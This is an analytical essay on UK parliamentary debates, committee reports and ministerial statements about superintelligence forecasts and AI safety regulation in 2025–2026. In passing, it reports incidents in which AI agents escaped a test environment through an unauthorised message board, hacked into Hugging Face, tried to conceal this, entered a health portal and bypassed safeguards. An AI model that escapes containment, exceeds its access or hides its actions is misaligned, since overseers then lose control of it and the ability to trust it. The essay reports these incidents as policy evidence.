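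Berger had asked for the government's opinion, but Lord Leong, answering for the government, gave other people's, saying that "some experts believe that AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030". In her reply, Berger treated this as confirmation that superintelligence was expected "over the course of the next couple of years". She had dropped "some experts" and "could" and shortened nearly five years to about two, and Leong did not correct her.

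Tarassenko told the House that the second International AI Safety Report was coming out that day and had found AI improving faster than anticipated. He asked for a group of experts to study what this meant for superintelligence. Leong replied that AISI had carried out more than 30 tests "in the last couple of months". In January he had said that AISI had tested more than 30 models, without specifying a period. Both statements could be true, but he may have mistakenly given AISI's total to date as the figure for the last couple of months.

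Lord Ranger of Northwood, a Conservative, gave a much later date. He said most experts predicted AGI, which he also called "the singularity", for "between 2040 and 2045, if at all". He used this to argue that the House should concentrate on the present, and asked how small British AI companies could win more government contracts. He declared that he had co-founded an alliance of such companies. Like Berger, he cited a date that suited his argument. Leong said Ranger was "absolutely right to highlight this issue", apparently meaning the contracts, and did not mention that Ranger's date was at least ten years later than Berger's.

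Markham came closest to asking for what was missing. He noted that Elon Musk had just forecast a world in which robots outnumber people, and wanted the country's "best minds" to produce their own forecast. According to Parallel Parliament, Leong answered with figures on spending and skills, but did not mention the scenarios to 2030 that the Government Office for Science had published in 2023.

### Where the dates could have come from

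No speaker named the source of a date in any of these debates.

| Date | Speaker | What would arrive | When | Attributed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Fairfax | Superintelligence | Possibly as early as 2030 | Nobody |
| 8 January | Leong | AGI | By 2030 | "Some experts" |
| 29 January | Clement-Jones | Superintelligence | Within 5 to 10 years (2031 to 2036) | "Many experts" |
| 3 February | Leong | AI that exceeds human capabilities | By 2030 | "Some experts" |
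| 3 February | Berger | Superintelligence | Next couple of years | Leong |
| 3 February | Ranger | AGI, "the singularity" | 2040 to 2045, if at all | "Most experts" |

Leong said in January that AGI could arrive by 2030, and in February that AI could exceed human capabilities by then. Most likely, he or his officials reused a line and changed the term to fit Berger's question. The government's written answers were more cautious. Lloyd's answer of 17 December and one by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, on 21 January gave no year. Both referred to "considerable debate and uncertainty", Lloyd's about both AGI and superintelligence and Narayan's about AGI.

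The 2030 date has real support. Company heads were forecasting similar dates, and all five witnesses who gave dates to Canada's ethics committee that winter thought AI could match or surpass people by about 2031. But most of these forecasters worked for AI companies, had relied on people who did, or were campaigning for a ban.

Ranger's use of the word "singularity" suggests that the 2045 date may come from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor. In a 2005 book, Kurzweil predicted that the singularity, a transformation of human life by machine intelligence, would come that year. But he expected AI to reach human level by 2029. On that view, Leong's January date for AGI and Ranger's date for the singularity could both be right, and Ranger's mistake was to treat the two events as one.

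He may instead have had a survey in mind. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. Their combined answers implied a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If the chance rose steadily between those years, it would be about 16% by 2030. This supports Leong's claim that "some experts" thought 2030 possible. A date in the 2040s is also a reasonable middle estimate, but most experts did not share it, since half the probability fell after 2047.

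Both men could therefore have cited the same survey. A peer would have learned more from hearing "a one in six chance by 2030 and an even chance by 2047" than from both of their statements together. By February 2026, however, the survey predated two years of rapid progress. Researchers' views had also been changing fast, as the same team's survey a year before that one had put the even chance at 2060.

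### What the neutral papers could still do

The Library and POST papers gave no forecast dates, so a peer who wanted one had to get it from someone arguing for a position. The research staff had followed their neutrality rules, but this did not make the debate more neutral. They could have printed the survey result, the company heads' forecasts and LeCun's doubts, with names and definitions. Berger could then have asked Leong which experts he meant, and readers would still have been free to choose among the views.

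The papers as they stand can be defended on the grounds that people cannot compare forecasts until they agree on what they are forecasting. George Musser made a related point about the companies in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, an article for Scientific American, where he wrote that the meaning of "AGI" "has slipped". A peer with POST's glossary open on 3 February could have seen that Berger and Ranger were using different terms, and asked Leong which term his date was for. Campaigners and ministers have little reason to clarify the terms, since a vague one lets them use whichever date suits them. But Parliament's three research bodies have yet to agree on a shared vocabulary for superintelligence.

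In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement of 7 September, Narayan (2026) told MPs that the length of hacking tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. That is roughly a fivefold increase each year, and the newest models were well ahead of that trend. The finding gives no date for superintelligence, but it gave ministers better numbers than they had before, because it has a named source, AISI, and a clear unit, and the institute can repeat the tests. Narayan also reported several incidents over the summer in which AI agents had acted in ways their operators did not intend.

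In the October briefing, Rough described one of these incidents, in which agents running on an OpenAI model escaped an internal testing environment, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to conceal what they had done. After this incident, the January statement that AI systems could not undermine human control needed at least a qualification. Rough still called superintelligence "hypothetical" and wrote that people were debating whether it was possible. Her summary included neither a forecast nor AISI's measured trend.

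The campaign continued to grow in September, when more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, and the government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). On 11 September Lord Goldsmith asked what ministers were discussing with other governments about the dangers of superintelligent AI. Lord Wood replied in writing on 28 September, describing AISI's work with its foreign counterparts without using the word "superintelligent". On 30 November Burnham called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), a principle that, like Warnock's 14-day rule, does not depend on a date.

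## Two British committee reports of autumn 2026

Two select committees also took evidence on these questions in the months around the debates. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, heard a forecast that gave dates and a percentage for human-level AI, then published a report mostly about discrimination, privacy and redress. Two months later the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (the business committee) warned that AI was advancing faster than people could manage its risks. It relied heavily on what AI agents had already done and wanted the government to have powers to check what they might do next.

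### A 90% forecast

*Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) is the transcript of a session on 17 December 2025 in which six members of the Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned two American academics. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who has written books on superintelligence, told members that its developers had no way of controlling it. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School studies the effects of AI on work and education.

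Lord Murray asked what AI would do over the next ten years, and how certain the witnesses were. Yampolskiy cited prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the price of a bet reflects the odds. He said they pointed to human-level AI, meaning software that could do any online employee's job, between 2027 and 2030. He expected companies to then use it to build better AI, and superintelligence to follow soon after. He thought there was "probably a 90% chance of that happening within that timeframe".

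Yampolskiy did not make clear what he meant by "that". He had just described mass unemployment, but he then said that having a technology is different from using it, since video calls were possible in the 1970s but rare until smartphones. He therefore probably meant capability alone. "That timeframe" could mean the years to 2030 or Murray's ten years, and a 90% chance by 2035 is a much weaker claim than a 90% chance by 2030. Murray next asked how to stop superintelligence, so the committee never found out what Yampolskiy meant. Yampolskiy also did not name the markets or give their definition of human-level AI.

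Mollick gave members a reason to distrust forecasters in general. He said that in 2022 some of the world's best forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while insiders gave it 8%. Two companies' systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. Both groups had been too cautious, so the example does not support the view that Yampolskiy's dates are too early. It slightly favours the insiders, who had thought the result about three and a half times as likely as the forecasters had. But it is a single question, and Mollick presumably chose it because the answer was surprising.

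His other evidence was a test by OpenAI, which had asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to set typical tasks from their own fields. The tasks took other experts at least four to eight hours on average. A third group compared the human and AI work without knowing which was which. In the summer of 2025, graders preferred the best model's work about 48% of the time, and by December a newer model had passed 70%. The best model in the summer was Claude, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. That makes the test more believable than if OpenAI's own model had won.

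Sir Desmond Swayne asked the witnesses to rate their concern about superintelligence and the right to life from one to ten. Yampolskiy said 11. Mollick, who was more sceptical that anyone would build superintelligence, said four or five, but told members not to let his answer discourage them from "listening to the 11s". The rating combines how likely a disaster is with how bad it would be, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% might reasonably say ten. Neither answer can therefore be converted into a probability.

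Yampolskiy wanted Britain to ban general superintelligence and seek an international ban, while allowing narrow systems such as those that predict protein shapes. He suggested that inspectors could tell the two apart by their training data, because a general system needs nearly all the data available and a biological one might need only DNA. This would give inspectors something to examine besides computing power. But ordinary chatbots also learn from very diverse data, so a ban would need another test to exclude them. Developers also keep their data secret. Yampolskiy accepted that such measures would at best delay the problem.

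Mollick asked for a fast-moving advisory or regulatory body that stayed close to the newest models. He also told members that no secret AI model was available only to a few favoured organisations, and that companies released almost every technology to the whole world at once. Four months later Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which showed why he wanted such a body.

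### The human rights report

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. The committee received over 70 written submissions and held ten oral sessions, at least one of them with major technology firms. In the summary, members wrote that AI was developing at a pace that left governments at risk of "being left behind". The summary does not mention superintelligence, existential risk or a date for any future capability, and the contents page has no heading for any of these.

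Members wrote instead about sexualised deepfakes, software that profiles prisoners, facial recognition, and systems that flag workers for discipline without good reason. They attributed no claims in the summary to the technology firms. They concluded that the firms had "far too much freedom" to pass legal responsibility to the businesses and public bodies that use their products. This finding is about contracts and law, and does not depend on whether or how fast AI is improving.

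The committee's introduction to the technology was already a little out of date. Members described AI agents as "small, specialised pieces of software" that can work alone or together, which fits an agent that processes refunds but not the general-purpose OpenAI agents that had hacked into Hugging Face in July. Members acknowledged that much had happened since they finished taking evidence, and that no report could stay current.

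In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill, a single regulator with power to punish companies, and prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. It also wanted to prohibit some uses outright, such as subliminal techniques and the misuse of profiling or biometric data, but did not include Yampolskiy's ban.

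The omission is striking because the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, was campaigning for such a ban. He introduced his superintelligence bill on 8 September, according to Stan, and the committee ordered its report to be printed the next day. The membership had also changed, and only three of the 12 members listed in the report had been at the hearing with Yampolskiy. The committee's specialist adviser was Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics, whereas the Lords committee of 2023 had chosen a computer scientist. A different adviser might have given the forecasts more space.

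There is a legal case for leaving them out. The European Court of Human Rights has held that a state must act on a "real and immediate" risk to life that it knows about, and a disputed forecast of superintelligence would be hard to classify as immediate. The harms in the report were already happening to identifiable people. But Swayne's question was about the right to life, and the committee could have explained in a paragraph why it was not pursuing the point. The summary does not mention that one witness had forecast human-level AI by 2030, or that another had produced good evidence of how quickly models were learning to do office work.

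### The summer's incidents as evidence

By the time the human rights committee reported, other MPs were asking about AI agents that had got out of control. On 4 September, Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, wrote to Narayan, the AI minister, about the Hugging Face attack. In the letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she wrote that the agents had got past the limits of their test by communicating through an unauthorised message board. She asked whether companies had to report such events and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

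Onwurah's letter also raised a conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, the government adviser, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic but intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it involving AI. She asked what would stop him from passing on commercially valuable information. The Commons science committee had quoted Clifford's 2023 warning about dangerous models. He gave that warning three years before he took the job, so the conflict does not make it wrong.

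The incidents that Narayan described to MPs on 7 September included some reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself. In each one, an operator had left an agent to work on a task for hours or days with little or no further instruction. AISI's inclusion matters because its staff test models for a living and had no product to protect, so commercial haste cannot entirely explain the problem.

Incidents show more convincingly than forecasts that something can happen, but they are weaker evidence of how often it happens. Parliament had a list of incidents but no count of the tasks companies had run. Suppose agents had escaped their limits ten times in a summer. That would be one escape per thousand tasks if companies had run 10,000 long, unsupervised tasks, but one per million if they had run 10 million. Parliament also relied on companies to report their own failures, so a developer that hid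 them would have looked safer than one that published its own.

### The October hearing

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to a hearing on 13 October. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists possible questions for the hearing, none of them about when the companies expect AGI. The committee might ask whether companies should decide for themselves if a model needs independent testing, and whether they would accept a duty to report deception, unauthorised copying and signs that human control is failing. It might also ask what would stop competition from lowering safety standards.

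The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) records three panels, an hour apart. The first had four AI researchers, including former OpenAI employees Steven Adler, who had testified in Canada, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress. The second had four company witnesses, and the third had AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and two senior officials. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had sent a witness to the Commons or Lords inquiries in 2023, so this was an improvement. But three of the company witnesses, including Anthropic's Lord Booth-Smith, a member of the House of Lords, had "policy" in their job titles. As in the Lords inquiry, members were therefore mostly questioning people who did not build the models.

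The committee put the former employees' evidence to the companies straight away, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The order of the panels helped it do so. In Canada, by contrast, a false statement about superintelligence had gone uncorrected because time ran out.

Koopman (2026), in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*, reported that a former OpenAI researcher told members that an Anthropic employee had considered a 5% chance of AI plotting against humanity. This is second-hand evidence about someone at a different company, and an AI system that plots might not succeed. Five per cent is about the top of the range British intelligence analysts call a "remote chance", the phrase the Lords had used in 2024 for existential risk. The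 Lords committee and the researcher could therefore have had similar numbers in mind and still disagreed about whether the risk was tolerable.

### "Faster than our ability"

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 10 November, exactly four weeks after that hearing, and published it on 18 November. The report's central claim, in paragraph 2, is that "frontier AI is advancing faster than our ability to manage its risks". The footnote reads "Q6–7; Q13; Q16; Q23", with no indication of which hearing those questions come from.

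They may come from the committee's earlier inquiry into AI and the workforce. The previous footnote cites questions 6 and 7 of that inquiry's hearing on 14 April, and the report's first footnote has bare numbers that match its hearing with ministers in July. But bare numbers in a committee report normally refer to its own inquiry. In that case they would be questions from October, the earliest of which would have gone to the former insiders. The reader has to guess between two sets of witnesses with very different opinions.

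The April witnesses were Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, and Neil Lawrence, the Cambridge professor who had warned the Lords about regulatory capture. Their evidence is in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), under the committee's former name. In answer to question 6, about Britain's strengths, Hall suggested that the country could lead in testing AI products, because companies could currently release anything to the public. She called this "a wild west" and an experiment that nobody could undo. In answer to question 7, she said that untested products could endanger people, companies and national safety.

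This supports the second half of the committee's sentence, about poor management of the risks, but not the first. When asked moments later how to decide which products to allow, Hall said that AI was "not moving as quickly as they tell us" and that there was time to develop the measurements. Her position is consistent, since even slow progress will get ahead of a country that tests nothing. But she expected testing to catch up, so members who relied on her for "faster" would have been citing someone who thought the opposite.

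Hall was also suspicious of the companies' warnings. Anthropic had just said that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and she recalled that OpenAI had said the same of an early GPT model in February 2019. "They cry wolf all the time," she said, adding that such announcements were also a signal to customers to get ready to buy. The 2019 precedent made her suspicion reasonable, but Epoch AI's June review later supported part of Anthropic's warning. Lawrence compared politicians since ChatGPT's release to the crowds in the film *Life of Brian*, who are so anxious that they follow anyone who sounds sure of the way forward. He still called AI one of the most transformative technologies people were ever likely to see.

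If the committee meant the October hearing, the insiders' evidence probably fits its sentence better. But those witnesses had been alarmed enough to leave their employers, so the committee should have told readers that the claim came from them.

Whichever hearing it was, "faster" compares two speeds, and the committee would have needed a measure of both. AISI's finding that the length of hacking tasks doubles every five months measures the first. Nobody had given Parliament a similar figure for the second, such as how long an expert takes to break a new model's safeguards, measured every few months. Two paragraphs after making this claim about the present, the members seem to have been less sure, writing that risks "may outpace our ability to understand, monitor and mitigate" them.

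The summary has firmer support. Members wrote that agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. The first claim matches the Hugging Face case, and the second probably refers to the OpenAI agent that entered an Australian health portal.

### The ten gaps

The committee then identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety:

1. Acceptable risk: nobody has defined which harms are unacceptable or how much risk is too much.
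2. Model access: no law entitles the government to examine a model.
3. Verification: nobody independent has to check companies' claims about safety.
4. Internal use: controls on how companies train, contain and use unreleased models are too weak.
5. Safety evidence: companies need not show that a model is safe before they release it.
6. Incidents: companies have no duty to report them.
7. Power to stop: the government cannot restrict or halt a model's use.
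8. Irreversible release: safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can take back.
9. Liability: people harmed by AI lack adequate routes to compensation.
10. Whistleblowers: employees who report dangers have too little protection.

On the second gap, the Commons science committee had asked ministers in 2024 for disclosure. The business committee went further and wanted the institute to have a legal power of access. It pointed out that voluntary cooperation guaranteed neither access to a model before release nor any action when the institute and a company disagreed about a model's safety. A company that has spent heavily on a model is most likely to withhold cooperation when the institute's results are worst for the company.

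Testers need enough access, not just some. If a model does something dangerous in one long task out of 10,000, testers who run 1,000 tasks have about a 90% chance of never seeing it. They would need to run around 30,000 to bring that chance down to 5%. A company with millions of customers would pass that number quickly, so the public could discover the behaviour before the institute did. A right to examine a model for a few days would therefore be much less useful than a right to test it for weeks with plenty of computing power.

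Verification also needs permission to publish. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, later told the prime minister that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company used AI to keep AI safe. Byrne did not give Anthropic's reasons, which may have been good ones, such as not helping attackers. But an evaluator cannot easily reassure Parliament if its client can delete its findings. A public body could read the full version and tell members whether the deletions changed the conclusion.

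A British law would have limited reach because, as the committee noted, firms in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". Parliament could ban the sale of untested models in Britain, which would work on companies that wanted British customers. It could do little about an unreleased model running inside a laboratory in California, which is the fourth gap, or about a Chinese model that anyone can download. Foreign governments can also obstruct Britain. In July Byrne told ministers that the United States had delayed British access to some advanced models.

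Members accepted that no single measure would be enough. They suggested combining specific laws, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

### From likelihoods to powers

The business committee covered many of the same topics as the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had in 2024, but argued differently.

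| | Lords committee, February 2024 | Business committee, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | About seven months | Four weeks from the October hearing to an agreed text |
| Horizon | Three years, and a decade for existential risk | "Short- and medium-term" measures, without dates |
| Evidence | 41 witnesses and over 900 pages of submissions | The 2026 incidents, 11 witnesses in October and an earlier inquiry |
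| Likelihoods | Existential risk "almost certain" not to materialise within three years | None in the summary |
| Main remedy | Warning indicators and mandatory tests for high-risk models | Legal powers over access, release and reporting |

The Lords considered how likely the dangers were, because most of the dangers had not happened yet. Their successors in the Commons could point to actual cases. Events could disprove the Lords' judgments but not the business committee's, because that committee did not say what would happen or when.

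It did print one dated forecast, but this was about AI's benefits. Citing the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), members wrote that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over the next decade. They calculated that this could be worth "up to" £38 billion in extra output each year and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Those figures use the top of the range, and the bottom would give about £12 billion and £120 billion. POST did much the same in 2023, printing consultants' figures for the economy but leaving out dates for AGI. Parliamentary authors seem to treat economic forecasts as ordinary evidence, even when the forecasts depend on how capable AI becomes.

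Closing most of the ten gaps does not require a forecast. A duty to report escapes is useful whether there are two a year or two hundred, and the reports would supply some of the warning indicators that the Lords had found missing. The first gap is an exception. If ministers decided, for example, to tolerate no more than a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, somebody would have to estimate that chance for each model, and the Lords had found that kind of estimate very difficult when they attempted it. The committee rightly wanted government, accountable to Parliament, to decide how much danger the public should accept.

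A case built on incidents can also miss some dangers. Small failures are a good guide to larger ones of the same type, as near misses are in aviation. They are less useful for predicting a danger that has no small version, or one that appears only when models pass some level of ability. Yampolskiy's argument was about dangers like these. A committee that waits for incidents will be well prepared for another incident like the Hugging Face one, but may have no evidence about the other dangers.

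### Replies from ministers and companies

Ministers did not dispute that AI was advancing quickly. When Byrne asked Narayan in July how Britain's approach to AI should change over the Parliament, the minister asked to give "a diagnosis of the present" rather than a forecast, according to the Business and Trade Committee. Most of his evidence was about growth. He said Britain would concentrate on fields such as drug discovery and chip design, and on spreading AI through the economy, rather than spend heavily on building its own leading language model. On this view, Britain gains influence over AI by making things other countries need. Strict rules that drove companies away could weaken that influence, though Narayan did not put it so bluntly.

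His colleague Blair McDougall, who was responsible for small businesses, told members that someone who understood AI this week would find in a couple of months that a new model had overturned what they knew. He was explaining why firms found AI confusing to buy, but a regulator would have the same difficulty keeping up.

The government had already said that Sobel's ban was not the right approach, but it mostly kept its options open on regulation. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne on 23 September that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". After the October hearing, Byrne said officials had admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act. This is a weaker objection to regulating than the one ministers made in 2024, when they refused to rush before they understood the risks. By convention, the government has until mid-January 2027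 to answer the committee's report.

The companies did not present a common case against new rules, and Byrne described "disarray among the tech giants" over which ones were needed. He wanted legislation, and disagreement among the companies helped his argument, but his description is plausible because the four firms have different products. Meta, for instance, has released models for anyone to download, so rules on irreversible release could burden it more than a company that keeps its models closed. Smaller firms are likely to raise the familiar objection about regulatory capture, which the human rights committee's proposal of lighter duties for low-risk systems would partly address.

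### The prime minister and the AISI letter

On 30 November Andy Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, where select committee chairs question the prime minister. Byrne (2026) published a transcript of their exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Byrne said some companies were beginning to use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop", and asked how Burnham would protect the country from systems advancing faster than people could make them safe.

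Burnham answered by reading from a letter he had received the day before, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). In it, the institute's directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. "How far this goes is highly uncertain," they added, including whether AI could ever build more capable AI with no human involvement. Byrne had therefore stated as fact something the government's own testers considered an open question. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about a quarter of its research also assumed human supervision.

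The second passage was close to the business committee's sentence, but more careful. The AI Security Institute (2026) believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. The MPs had written "is advancing" 11 days earlier. The institute was less confident even though it had spent three years testing models, while the MPs had mostly listened to people describing them. It was firmer about its own field. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), it said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems.

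Burnham deserves some credit for reading out the uncertainty, which legislators on both sides of the Atlantic had often dropped, but the main message of the official announcement omitted it. In that message, the Prime Minister's Office quoted him as saying that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point", and described progress as "much faster than anyone expected". The second claim is hard to defend, since Yampolskiy had told Parliament a year earlier to expect human-level AI from 2027.

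The prime minister also told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. November's total was therefore more than six times the monthly average for that period. But he did not give the number of attacks, so the rise could have been from two a month to 13 or from 200 to 1,300. Organisations may also have become more likely to report attacks, because one on the Department for Work and Pensions that month had put the subject in the news. While investigations continued, his office said that the speed and nature of that attack suggested the use of AI tools.

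Burnham proposed four principles for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027: human control, openness about risks, independent verification, and AI for good. Byrne said they echoed his committee's report. They did on verification, and Burnham suggested placing independent experts inside the laboratories. But none of the four principles would give the government the power to stop a model, which the committee had proposed.

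Byrne asked whether the companies would accept the principles. Burnham replied that he had spoken to some of them directly and that "even they are becoming worried". Two days earlier he had asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind what they were seeing in their own research and how concerned they were about the pace. The public heard only his summary of those calls, and MPs had no chance to question either man about them. For the time being, Burnham was asking the companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation, which they could decline.
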